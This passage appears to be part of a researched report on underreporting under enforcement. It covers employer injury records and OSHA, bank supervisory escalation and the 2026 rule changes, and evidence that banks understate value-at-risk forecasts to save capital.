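Private employers reported 2.4 million injuries and illnesses for 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026). The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of labor unions, estimates the true total at 5 million to 7.5 million a year, according to Aggregates and Mining Today's *AFL-CIO and OSHA Commemorate Workers Memorial Day*. The same article gives the reported number as nearly 3.1 million, which would mean that 41 to 62 percent of injuries are recorded. Unions have an interest in a high estimate, but independent research also suggests that many injuries go unrecorded.

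Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues (2006), in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, matched several sets of Michigan records, including workers' compensation claims. They concluded that the national survey of employers missed 61 percent of cases, and perhaps as many as 68 percent. Matching tends to exaggerate the gap, because a misspelled name can make one injury look like two. Johnson and colleagues cite a comparison of 2003 reports with insurance claims, which found no systematic undercount, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on the method and the injuries covered.

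Another reason for caution is that recorded injuries fell faster than deaths. Between 1996 and 2011, recorded injuries and illnesses in private industry fell 53 percent, from 7.4 to 3.5 per 100 workers, while deaths on the job fell 27 percent, from 4.8 to 3.5 per 100,000 workers. Some of the difference may reflect less complete records. But OSHA also changed the definition of a recordable injury in 2002, and many deaths at work come from road crashes and murders, which factory safety does little to prevent.

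Even serious injuries go unreported. Employers must notify OSHA within 24 hours when a worker loses an eye, has an amputation or is admitted to a hospital. They filed 9,034 such reports in 2024, according to OSHA's *2024 Annual Report of work-related severe injuries and illnesses*. The rate was 6.7 per 100,000 workers, 14 percent below the average for 2015 to 2023. OSHA warns that underreporting may affect the figures. A drop in the share of severe injuries reported from 50 to 43 percent would be enough to produce the whole decline. The inspector general estimates that half or more go unreported, so a shift of that size is plausible, but there is no evidence that it happened.

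After such a report, OSHA either asks the employer to investigate the accident itself or opens an inspection. The first option is a sensible way to encourage reporting, because it puts less of a burden on employers who report honestly. An employer who fails to report also loses the good-faith discount, but only if OSHA finds out.

### Whether underreporting rises with the stakes

Some errors in injury records have little to do with penalties. Sara Wuellner and David Bonauto (2014) interviewed the people who keep these records at workplaces in Washington State and found that about 90 percent of the workplaces did not fully follow OSHA's recordkeeping rules. Many of the record keepers seem to have misunderstood the rules, which are complicated, and such errors would remain even if no one used the figures for anything.

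Employers seem to underreport injuries more when the stakes are higher. In 1981 OSHA told its inspectors to check a factory's injury log on arrival and leave without inspecting if the rate was below the average for manufacturing. John Ruser and Robert Smith (1988) studied the change and concluded that it led employers to report fewer injuries than occurred. This is the clearest evidence that using an injury count for enforcement makes the count less accurate, because employers had been keeping the same logs before the policy began.

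Li and Singleton found no sign that employers underreported injuries to avoid inspection under the later program. Employers did not cluster just below the cutoff, and OSHA rarely cited anyone for bad records. Among workplaces inspected again within a year, 0.32 percent of those above the cutoff and 0.35 percent of those below it received a recordkeeping citation. But employers sent in their figures before OSHA set the cutoffs, so they had no precise number to aim for. Those who wanted to avoid an inspection would have reported as low a rate as they dared, and the distribution would still look smooth even if many did so. Under the 1981 rule, by contrast, employers could work out in advance roughly what rate would send the inspector away.

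The largest stakes may come from private contracts. Walter Cardin was the safety manager for a contractor that maintained power plants for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility. The contractor earned more than $2.5 million in bonuses for its low injury rate. Cardin had left out or misclassified more than 80 injuries, including broken bones and torn ligaments, and in 2013 a judge sentenced him to six and a half years in prison. The case shows that even serious injuries can go unrecorded when a large bonus depends on a low injury rate, though one prosecution doesn't show how common this is.

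Tahira Probst and colleagues (2008) compared the injury logs of 38 construction contractors with medical claims from an insurance program that covered them. Contractors whose workers rated the company's commitment to safety as poor had left 81 percent of eligible injuries off the log, and even those with good ratings had left out 47 percent. Clients who choose contractors by their injury rates could therefore be misled, because the contractors with poor safety ratings had the least complete records.

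The evidence on insurance premiums is mixed because premiums can both make workplaces safer and lead employers to discourage workers from filing claims. Reviews led by the Canadian economist Emile Tompa found moderate evidence that employers have fewer claims when premiums depend more on past claims. Most of these studies count claims, so they can't separate the two effects. Deaths are a better measure, and Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi (1989) estimated that the US rate of deaths on the job would be at least a fifth higher without workers' compensation. This suggests that part of the drop in claims comes from safer workplaces.

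Claims suppression is also common enough to matter. A 2020 study by the consulting firm Prism Economics for the insurer in British Columbia estimated that employers openly discouraged or blocked claims for about 4 to 13 percent of work injuries. Many more workers never filed for other reasons, such as not knowing they could. Ontario banned claims suppression in 2015 and raised the maximum fine for companies to C$500,000.

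### Protecting the workers who report

An employer can keep injuries off its log without falsifying anything if workers don't report them. GAO surveyed doctors and nurses who treat work injuries and reported in 2009 that more than half had felt pressure from company officials to play injuries down. More than a third had been asked by employers or workers to provide less treatment than an injury needed so that it would stay off the log. About two thirds had seen workers who feared discipline for reporting an injury. In a 2012 report, GAO estimated that 22 percent of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates, for example with a bonus after a month without an accident. If one worker reports a sprained wrist, all of their coworkers can lose the bonus.

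US law has long banned retaliation against workers who report injuries, but a worker had to complain within 30 days. In 2016 OSHA issued a rule that lets it cite an employer without a complaint. The agency initially warned that bonuses tied to injury rates and automatic drug tests after accidents could break the rule. In 2018 it said that most of these programs were acceptable, as long as the employer took steps to make workers feel free to report. OSHA still has to show that the employer penalized the worker because of the report, which is difficult when the employer says the penalty was for breaking a safety rule.

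Independent checks would not depend on workers having the courage to come forward. Since 2024, workplaces with at least 100 employees in the more dangerous industries have had to send OSHA the details of each recorded injury as well as a yearly total. State insurance agencies hold claims from many of the same workplaces. Matching the two sets of records every year would reveal injuries that appear in only one, but it would still miss any injury that a worker never mentioned to anyone.

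## How bank supervisors escalate from private findings to public orders

Bank examiners, unlike workplace inspectors, don't have to wait for anyone to come forward. US law lets them read a bank's books, and at the largest banks they do so all year. But the most important figure in those books, how much the bank will lose on its loans, is the bank's own estimate. Supervisors also keep most of their findings secret, whereas New York restaurants must post their grades. A bank's customers usually learn of a poor record only when a supervisor publishes an order or the bank fails.

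### From a private finding to a closed bank

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share responsibility for state-chartered banks. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, loans, management, earnings, ability to meet withdrawals and exposure to market prices, and give it an overall rating. These ratings are confidential, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*.

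Examiners who find a problem can choose from responses of increasing severity. The table is based on the OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), a manual for the agency's staff.

| Step | What it means for the bank | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | Advice it may ignore | No |
| Matter requiring attention | A finding it must correct | No |
| Memorandum of understanding | A signed agreement, not legally binding | No |
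| Consent order or cease-and-desist order | Binding, and a court can enforce it | Yes |
| Fine | Often for violating an order | Yes |
| Receivership | The government takes over the bank and closes or sells it | Yes |

An order can also limit a bank's growth, or require it to repay customers or hire qualified managers. Banks are not allowed to tell outsiders about the private steps, so a depositor can't find out that a bank has signed a memorandum of understanding.

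Supervisors decide whether to escalate based on how the bank responded at the previous step, without using points or a look-back window. Failing to correct a finding in time can lead to a memorandum, failing to comply with the memorandum is strong evidence for an order, and willfully violating an order is a ground for receivership. In this respect, the process resembles the pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. Supervisors also consider whether managers have a history of fixing problems, and they can skip steps in urgent cases.

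In May 2023 the OCC added a policy that came closer to setting a threshold. ABA Banking Journal (2023), a trade publication, reported that the agency would look for "persistent weaknesses," which could include a poor overall or management rating for more than three years, failure to carry out an order on time, or multiple enforcement actions. Banks with these weaknesses could face restrictions. The OCC deleted the policy in August 2026 as part of changes described below.

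### Fixed steps when capital falls

Supervisors who can choose when to act can also delay. Hundreds of American savings institutions failed in the 1980s, many of them long after becoming insolvent. Congress then limited supervisors' discretion with a 1991 law that created prompt corrective action, a set of measures that follow when a bank's capital falls below fixed levels. Capital is what the owners would have left if the bank sold its assets at their recorded value and paid its debts.

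The table uses the simplest of several capital ratios, capital divided by assets. The last column shows how much a bank with $1 billion in assets and $60 million in capital would have to lose to fall into each category.

| Category | Ratio | Main measures | Loss needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | No dividends that would leave the bank undercapitalized | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% to 5% | Limits on deposits bought through brokers | $10.5 million |
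| Undercapitalized | 3% to 4% | Limits on growth, and a plan to restore capital within 45 days | $20.8 million |
| Significantly undercapitalized | 2% to 3% | Limits on executive pay, and at least one further step, such as raising capital or replacing directors | $30.9 million |
| Critically undercapitalized | 2% or less | Receivership, normally within 90 days | $40.8 million |

Prompt corrective action is not really a sanction with memory, because a bank whose capital ratio falls below 4 percent for the third time faces the same measures as one whose ratio does so for the first time. Past mistakes affect the measures only by reducing the bank's capital, and the measures end when the bank has raised enough new capital.

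Prompt corrective action's fixed capital levels make it harder for officials to delay, but only if the recorded capital ratio is right. Banks also tend to report losses well after the bad lending decisions that caused them. GAO concluded in 2011 that prompt corrective action had not prevented large losses to the deposit insurance fund in the financial crisis, partly because capital often falls only after a bank is in serious trouble.

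### Losses that banks leave out

Suppose the bank in the table has lost $25 million on its loans. Its true ratio is 3.6 percent, so the law should limit its growth. If it reports only $10 million of the losses, its ratio is 5.05 percent and it stays in the top category. By hiding the other $15 million, it avoids every measure that low capital would trigger.

Jeffery Gunther and Robert Moore (2003), in *Loss Underreporting and the Auditing Role of Bank Exams*, found that troubled American banks understated their losses and that corrections tended to follow an examiner's visit. A bank's reports are therefore least reliable when it is in trouble and examiners have not visited recently.

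Laura Blattner, Luísa Farinha and Francisca Rebelo (2023) studied what happened after the European Banking Authority unexpectedly told a group of large banks to hold more capital in 2011, which left some Portuguese banks short. Portuguese rules required banks to set aside more money the longer a loan was overdue. The researchers compared how long banks said loans had been overdue with how long borrowers had really failed to pay, and found that banks had understated the time. The affected banks cut their lending overall but lent more to struggling firms whose losses they had underreported. The new loans kept these firms from defaulting, and defaults would have forced the banks to admit the losses.

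The researchers estimate that the resulting waste of capital explains about a fifth of Portugal's fall in productivity in 2012. That figure depends on a model of the whole economy, but the detailed loan records make it hard to dispute that banks hid bad loans. Hiding them also did a kind of harm that leaving an injury off a log doesn't, because banks had to make more bad loans to keep the earlier ones off the record.

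Strict examiners uncover more of these losses. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) compares state and federal examiners, who take turns at the same state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. When federal examiners were in charge, banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios. Borrowers don't default according to the examination schedule, so most of the extra bad loans must already have existed. The higher capital ratios suggest that banks also became more careful. More banks failed in states where examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts, though those states may have differed in other ways.

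Anna Costello, João Granja and Joseph Weber (2019) measured this difference in strictness and compared it with corrections to banks' financial reports. Strict regulators were more likely to make banks correct their reports to show lower income, and the effect was stronger before the financial crisis. As with the restaurant inspections in Florida, a firm's record can get worse because regulators are examining the firm more carefully.

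### What public orders do

Manthos Delis, Panagiotis Staikouras and Chris Tsoumas (2017), in *Formal Enforcement Actions and Bank Behavior*, examined formal actions over the financial safety of American banks from 2000 to 2010. After an action, banks held fewer risky assets and a smaller share of bad loans, but their capital did not rise. The effects were weaker after the financial crisis, presumably because banks had less room to improve.

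A bank's share of bad loans can fall because it lends more carefully, but it can also fall because of bookkeeping. If a bank has $1 billion in loans, of which $50 million are bad, and writes off $20 million of the bad ones, its share of bad loans drops from 5 to 3.1 percent, although no borrower has repaid anything. The share can also fall through regression to the mean, because banks are more likely to attract enforcement when their assets are unusually risky.

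An earlier version of the same study, *Enforcement actions and bank behavior* by Delis, Staikouras and Tsoumas, was less favorable. It found that sanctions reduced risky assets but increased the risk of insolvency, possibly because they came too late. The conclusions changed enough between versions that they should be treated with some caution.

Publicity adds its own penalty. Delis, Staikouras and Tsoumas (2019) found in *Supervisory enforcement actions and bank deposits* that deposits at punished banks fell by 8.5 percent in the following year. Uninsured deposits, which customers can lose if a bank fails, fell by 14.5 percent, and insured deposits by 7.4 percent. Insured customers had little to fear, so some of the decline probably occurred because banks were shrinking and wanted fewer deposits.

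Until 1989 supervisors could keep their orders secret. In *Observing Enforcement*, Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy (2022) studied what changed when a law that year required supervisors to publish them. Supervisors issued more orders, intervened sooner and relied more on signals the public could also see. Uninsured deposits fell at banks under orders, especially where local news coverage was heavier. Publication therefore put pressure on officials as well as banks, much as the EPA's watch list put pressure on state agencies. It also carries a risk that other industries don't face, because a bank can collapse when people hear about its violations.

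Supervisors may also hesitate because severe actions can harm the local economy. In *The real effects of regulatory enforcement actions*, Danisewicz, McGowan and colleagues (2014) found that severe actions against banks operating in a single local market reduced lending, slowed local income growth and temporarily raised unemployment. An official who expects these effects may give a weak bank another chance, especially if its reported capital still looks adequate.

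Most of these studies also cover only the upper steps of the ladder. Fissel, Jacewitz and colleagues (2018), in *Supervisory Discipline and Bank Capital Management*, point out that private actions are much more numerous than formal ones. A bank that fixes its problems in response to a private memorandum never appears in a study of public orders. Many of the banks that do appear had already failed to respond to private pressure, so the studies may understate the effect of the ladder as a whole.

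### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It invested much of the new money in long-term bonds, whose market value fell when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, the bonds it planned to hold until they matured had lost about $15 billion in value, nearly as much as the bank's entire capital. Accounting rules let it leave these losses out of its capital, so it still counted as well capitalized and prompt corrective action never applied.

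Federal Reserve examiners had 31 open findings against Silicon Valley Bank when it failed in March 2023, about three times the average for similar banks, according to a review led by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. In August 2022 they had rated the bank's management as deficient and begun to prepare a memorandum of understanding. They had not finished it seven months later, when customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, in a single day.

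Barr's review blamed supervisors for gathering more and more evidence before acting. Others, including Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, concluded instead that examiners had spent too much effort on the bank's procedures and too little on its financial risks. There is evidence for both views. In three successive annual reviews, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk, the danger that mattered most, but they issued no finding about it until very late, in November 2022. The findings they did issue, including several from 2021 on the bank's ability to meet sudden withdrawals, had no consequences.

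Quicker escalation in August 2022 might not have saved the bank, because interest rates had already risen sharply and most of the losses had occurred. But an order could still have made the bank raise capital or arrange emergency funding before its customers panicked.

### Wells Fargo and Citigroup

Wells Fargo is an example of the opposite problem. Supervisors sanctioned the bank repeatedly for years. Its employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened possibly millions of accounts without customers' permission.

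| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | Authorities fine the bank $185 million over the accounts |
| February 2018 | The Federal Reserve caps its assets at their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion |
| April 2018 | Two regulators fine it $1 billion over car insurance and mortgage fees |
| September 2021 | The OCC fines it $250 million, partly for violating a 2018 order |
| December 2022 | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau orders it to pay $3.7 billion, including a $1.7 billion fine |
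| June 2025 | The Federal Reserve lifts the cap |

The first fine equaled about three days of Wells Fargo's profit. The cap on its assets was a much heavier sanction because it kept costing the bank money until supervisors were satisfied. If Wells Fargo would have earned 1 percent a year on additional assets, every $100 billion it could not add cost it $1 billion a year. Its rival JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.5 trillion in assets to more than $4 trillion while the cap was in force.

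The cap also kept a badly run bank from getting bigger, which is a mild form of incapacitation. It is harder to say how much the cap improved the bank's conduct. The bank replaced its chief executive twice and rebuilt its risk controls, but it took more than seven years to get the cap lifted, and there is no similar bank without a cap to compare it with.

In October 2020 the OCC fined Citigroup $400 million and ordered it to fix its risk management and unreliable data. In July 2024 the OCC and the Federal Reserve fined it another $136 million for making too little progress. The second fine was about a third of the first and equaled about five days of the previous year's profit. A fine of that size would give a bank little reason to hurry if money were its only consideration, though Citigroup was already spending billions on the repairs, so a bigger fine might not have sped them up.

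### Narrower findings since 2025

Since 2025 the agencies have limited what examiners may criticize and how they may escalate. A joint OCC and FDIC rule took effect on November 2, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to a law firm's note to clients, *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), an April memo to Federal Reserve staff, set out those standards, and the agency issued a further update in September.

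| | Finding that a bank must correct | Order for unsafe practices |
|---|---|---|
| OCC and FDIC | Imprudent conduct that "could reasonably be expected to" cause material financial harm | Imprudent conduct that is "likely" to do so |
| Federal Reserve, April 2026 | A "significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's finances | An "abnormal probability of abnormal harm" |

Under the joint rule, conduct that has already caused such harm also qualifies, as does imprudent conduct that poses a material risk to the deposit insurance fund. Examiners can still require a bank to correct violations of banking law.

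Supporters of the change say examiners had given banks too many minor criticisms. In a speech covered by JD Supra's *Regulatory Realignment* (2026), Bowman cited findings about gaps in documentation and attendance at committee meetings. Supporters also argued in comments on the joint rule that examiners had in effect been making policy in private, one bank at a time. The OCC expects the reduction in findings to save banks more than $100 million a year, partly because they will need fewer consultants. FDIC Chairman Travis Hill has said the purpose is to focus oversight, not weaken it (Law360, *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands*).

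Opponents argued that weak procedures are an early sign of financial trouble, and that once harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent. They also worried about large but improbable losses. A practice with a 10 percent chance of costing a bank $500 million has the same expected cost as one certain to lose $50 million, but only the second is clearly "likely" to do harm. The agencies replied that the clause on the insurance fund covers practices that make a bank's failure materially more probable. They declined to say what probability counts as likely, so the standard's effect will depend largely on how examiners interpret the word.

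The agencies also said that their test for findings could have caught the problems at Silicon Valley Bank, because examiners in 2022 could reasonably have foreseen that interest rates would rise. That may be true, but it answers only part of the criticism, because the bank had many findings and its supervisors failed to act when it did not fix them.

The new rules generally make escalation harder. The OCC and the FDIC no longer treat failure to correct a finding as an unsafe practice in itself, although the OCC can still respond with a memorandum of understanding. If a bank ignores an observation at several examinations in a row, examiners can't turn it into a binding finding for that reason alone, and they aren't allowed to track whether the bank acted on it. One commenter asked the agencies to allow escalation in such cases, but they refused because they want banks to use their own judgment.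 The OCC (2026) also announced the end of its policy on persistent weaknesses, and it will now lift an order once a bank has met the essential requirements.

The rules give more weight to a bank's past violations of law than to its past failures to follow advice. Repeated violations justify a binding finding. At banks the FDIC supervises, failing to correct a violation after being told to also justifies one.

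Federal Reserve examiners must now close a finding as soon as the bank has fixed the problem, without testing whether the fix lasts. If the problem returns, they can issue a new finding. This answers a fair complaint that examiners often kept findings open long after banks had done the work, which the OCC and the FDIC acknowledge. But some fixes don't last, as at some of the mines that received warning letters. Closing findings early also makes a recurring problem look like a series of new ones.

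The changes will make banks' records look better whether or not the banks are safer. The FDIC is reviewing its outstanding findings and will reclassify or close them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve made it easier for a large bank to count as "well managed." American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* reports that ratings then rose and that supervisors closed or downgraded a number of findings. Comparing the number of findings before and after 2025 will therefore mostly measure the new definitions. Bank failures and losses to the insurance fund would be better measures, but large failures are so rare that it could take a decade or more to see a difference.

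Under a September 2026 rule, nearly 200 smaller banks in good condition may also move from an examination every 12 months to one every 18, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*. Gunther and Moore's results suggest that any of these banks that runs into trouble could keep its losses hidden for longer. When examiners check whether a bank has fixed a problem, they must now also rely mainly on the bank's internal auditors, as long as they consider those auditors satisfactory.

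Under the Federal Reserve's April memo, if a bank finds a serious weakness itself and promptly starts to fix it, examiners will normally record an observation instead of a binding finding. This could make banks more open. The reporting models support this kind of concession, but it should work best for problems that examiners would probably have found anyway, because a bank that expects nobody to notice its losses still gains more by keeping quiet.

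## When a bank's own risk reports set its penalty

A bank can hide a bad loan for months, but its trading losses show up quickly because every day it revalues the stocks, bonds and currencies it trades. Supervisors use these daily results to check each bank's own forecast of its trading risk. If the losses exceed the forecast too often, the bank has to hold more capital.

### The forecast and the count

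The forecast, called value at risk, is the daily trading loss that a bank expects to exceed on only about one day in a hundred. A bank that reports a value at risk of $32 million expects to lose more than that on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. A day when the loss exceeds value at risk is called an exception.

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international banking standards. Under its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), supervisors count a bank's exceptions over the previous 12 months every quarter. They use the count to place the bank in a green, yellow or red zone and to set a multiplier for its capital requirement. The committee's current standard, *Internal models approach*, keeps the zones but changes the multipliers.

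| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | 1996 multiplier | Newer multiplier | Chance with an accurate forecast | Chance with a forecast 19% too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 | 6.7% | 10.9% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 | 2.7% | 13.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 | 0.3% | 14.0% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 | 0.1% | 11.6% |
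| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | Under 0.1% | 22.1% |

The newer multipliers are half the size because they apply to a different measure, the average loss on the worst days, but they rise by almost the same percentages. The last two columns assume that exceptions happen independently. If daily results follow a bell curve, a bank whose loss forecast is 19 percent too low will have losses above the forecast on three days in a hundred instead of one.

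Under the 1996 rules, the capital charge is normally

charge = multiplier × average value at risk over the past 60 days

The value at risk in this formula covers ten days, and banks usually get it by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten, about 3.16. A one-day value at risk of $32 million becomes about $100 million. The bank then needs $300 million of capital for its trading if it has four exceptions and $365 million, or 22 percent more, if it has seven. The fifth exception raises the requirement by $40 million, and each one after that, through the tenth, adds $10 million or $15 million. Further exceptions add nothing.

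In the yellow zone, supervisors normally raise the multiplier unless the bank can show that its model is sound and the exceptions were, for example, bad luck. In the red zone, the increase is automatic except in extraordinary circumstances, and supervisors can stop the bank from using its own model.

The number of exceptions depends on a forecast that the bank controls. The bank chooses how many years of past prices to use and how closely it expects different assets to move together. It can also double its bets without causing more exceptions, as long as it doubles its forecast. The count therefore measures whether the bank describes its risk accurately, not whether it takes too much. Livernois and McKenna similarly advise putting most of the penalty on false reports. The capital requirement deals with the risk itself.

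### What a low forecast saves

A low forecast reduces the capital a bank needs today but makes exceptions more likely, which raise the charge later. The table follows the bank above for two years. The bank starts in the green zone, and supervisors count its exceptions once, at the end of the first year.

| | Accurate forecast | Forecast 19% too low |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-day value at risk reported | $100 million | $81 million |
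| Capital this year | $300 million | $242 million |
| Average multiplier next year | 3.05 | 3.63 |
| Capital next year if the forecast is accurate from then on | $305 million | $363 million |
| Capital next year if the forecast does not change | $305 million | $293 million |

A bank that understates its risk for one year can hold $58 million less capital that year, but on average must hold $58 million more the next. If capital costs it 8 percent a year, it saves $4.6 million and later pays about $4.7 million, so it gains nothing. But a weak bank may only be able to raise capital by selling shares at a very low price. If capital costs it 20 percent this year and 8 percent next year, it saves $11.6 million and later pays $4.7 million.

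The bottom row shows that a bank can keep understating its risk and still need less capital than an honest one, because the Committee designed the increases mainly to correct the forecast, not to punish the bank. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the forecast covers only 98 percent of days, and raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.4 roughly makes up the difference. Any real punishment has to come from closer scrutiny or from losing permission to use the model. In practice supervisors count exceptions every quarter, so part of the higher charge would take effect sooner than in the example.

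Small understatements are hard to detect. A forecast that is about 12 percent too low still covers losses on 98 percent of days, and a bank using it would have a 44 percent chance of staying in the green zone. About one in nine banks with accurate forecasts would leave the green zone by chance.

### Evidence that banks understate their risk

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. They compared each bank's equity capital at the start of a quarter with its exceptions during that quarter. If forecasts are accurate, a bank should have about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, regardless of its capital or how much risk it takes. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the quarter. They estimate that this corresponds to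 understating value at risk by roughly 20 percent.

The comparison adjusts for lasting differences between banks and for market shocks common to all of them. The effect was larger at banks that traded more, after a fall in the bank's share price, and in periods of stress. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the same difference in capital was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. Capital is most expensive and a low forecast of risk is most profitable under these conditions.

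Begley and colleagues also compared banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank in the green zone wants to avoid the extra scrutiny that comes with a fifth exception, while one already in the yellow zone has less to lose from another. Banks with four to eight exceptions in the past three quarters, which could expect to end the year in yellow, averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. In Quebec, by contrast, drivers became more careful as they approached the limit, because they had not yet received the main penalty.

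This test is weaker than the comparison based on capital, partly because the yellow group contained only 24 observations. Exceptions also tend to cluster, so a bank that has just had several is likely to have more even if its incentives have not changed. Begley and colleagues reasonably argue that the quality of a bank's model should not change suddenly at the boundary, but with so few observations it is hard to tell a sudden jump from a steep rise.

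Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, studied loans that several banks make jointly to the same borrower. They found that banks with less capital reported lower risk on these loans. Differences between borrowers cannot explain the gap, since the banks were assessing the same loan.

### Evidence that banks overstate it

Earlier studies found the opposite. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002) found that forecasts at six large American banks between 1998 and 2000 were generally too cautious, although exceptions clustered after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) found only two exceptions at Canada's six largest banks over 7,354 trading days, when accurate forecasts should have produced 74. They estimated that the banks overstated their Value-at-Risk by 19 to 79 percent, depending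 on the bank.

The capital rules give banks little reason to be this cautious. If the bank in the example reported a value at risk 20 percent too high, it would need $60 million more capital. This would almost eliminate its risk of leaving the green zone, but that risk would otherwise add an average of only $5 million to its required capital. A bank might still think this worthwhile if it badly wants to avoid a review of its model or fears how investors would react to an exception. Pérignon and colleagues also suggest that banks overstate their risk because, when they add up the value at risk of different business lines, they underestimate how often a gain in one offsets a loss in another.

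Some of the caution may come from how banks counted their losses. Suppose a bank forecasts a loss of no more than $20 million, its positions lose $23 million, and it earns $5 million in fees the same day. It reports a loss of $18 million and no exception, although the forecast was too low. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their models on results that included fees and trading during the day. This could lead supervisors to accept bad models, and it could significantly reduce the capital banks had to hold. The current standard excludes fees.

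### What could reconcile the findings

Most of the disagreement disappears when the studies are compared by date. In Begley and colleagues' data, banks averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. Forecasts were too high in calm markets and too low in the financial crisis. The overall average was 0.54, close to the expected 0.63, so a supervisor who looked only at that figure would have thought the models worked well.

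O'Brien and Szerszen's *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (2014) found the same reversal at five large American banks. Before June 2007, the banks had almost no exceptions. During the crisis, losses exceeded the forecast on 2.7 to 4 percent of days at three banks, and on 5 and 10 percent at the other two. At 10 percent, a bank would have about 25 exceptions a year, well into the red zone.

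O'Brien and Szerszen attribute much of this to models that adjusted slowly. The banks based their forecasts on one to five years of past prices, so calm years kept the forecasts low long after markets had become volatile. A simple statistical model that gave more weight to recent results did better, and its exceptions did not cluster. Canadian banks seem to have coped better with the crisis. A student paper, Chen and Zheng's *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks* (2010), counted 47 exceptions at the five largest, against an expected 43. But that rate was still about 40 times the one Pérignon and colleagues had found.

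Risk models that adapt slowly could also explain part of the link between low capital and exceptions. Large unexpected losses may reduce a bank's capital, and the bank may then have more exceptions because its model is still out of date. Begley and colleagues reply that banks update their models regularly. They also found that reported value at risk followed past market volatility less closely when a bank was short of capital, which suggests that such banks used their freedom in modeling to keep their risk forecasts low.

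A bank that wants to save capital can put off updating its model, so it is hard to tell deliberate delay from ordinary slowness. Most likely, banks are cautious when capital is plentiful and become less so when it is scarce. The evidence for this is fairly good, but the 20 percent estimate is rough because outsiders cannot see what an honest forecast would have been.

### Excusing exceptions in 2020

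When markets fell sharply in March 2020, exceptions rose at many banks at once. Supervisors in several countries decided not to raise capital requirements in response. Britain let banks offset the effect of new exceptions by holding less capital against other trading risks. The European Union changed its law in June so that supervisors could ignore exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from flaws in a bank's model.

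The 1996 framework allowed supervisors to excuse exceptions when a single sudden change in markets caused many of them, but only in the most extraordinary circumstances. Raising every bank's capital charge in a panic could force banks to sell assets and make the panic worse.

The drawback is that banks may come to expect leniency in a crisis, which is when a low forecast saves them the most. Supervisors could reduce this problem by comparing banks with one another. If most banks have six exceptions in a turbulent year and one has 15, the market alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

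### The rules in 2026

The Basel Committee has since replaced the 1996 document, and its newer standard also counts exceptions for each trading desk. A desk with more than 12 in a year can no longer use the bank's model to set its capital and must use the regulators' formula instead. Any day when the bank can't produce a forecast or a result counts as an exception, so the bank can't improve its record by losing data, as local officials could when an air quality monitor missed a reading on a polluted day.

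Countries have been slow to adopt the standard, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). American regulators proposed their version on March 19, 2026 (OCC, *Regulatory Capital*, 2026). Under the proposal, they would approve models for each trading desk instead of for the whole firm (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). In the European Union, the final changes were still unsettled in early December (Wilkes, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, 2026). Britain was waiting to see both sets of proposals before finishing its own rules for models (Devasabai, *BoE's Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models*, 2026).

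Many banks may stop using their own models to calculate their capital charges. Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already operate under the new standard, chose the regulators' formula instead (Wood, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, 2026). Risk managers expect the planned reforms to increase the use of models only slightly (Wilkes, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, 2026). Under the formula, exceptions don't affect a bank's capital charge. The bank gains nothing by reporting a low value at risk, but it also loses a financial reason to forecast its losses accurately.

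## Protected reporting in aviation and nuclear power

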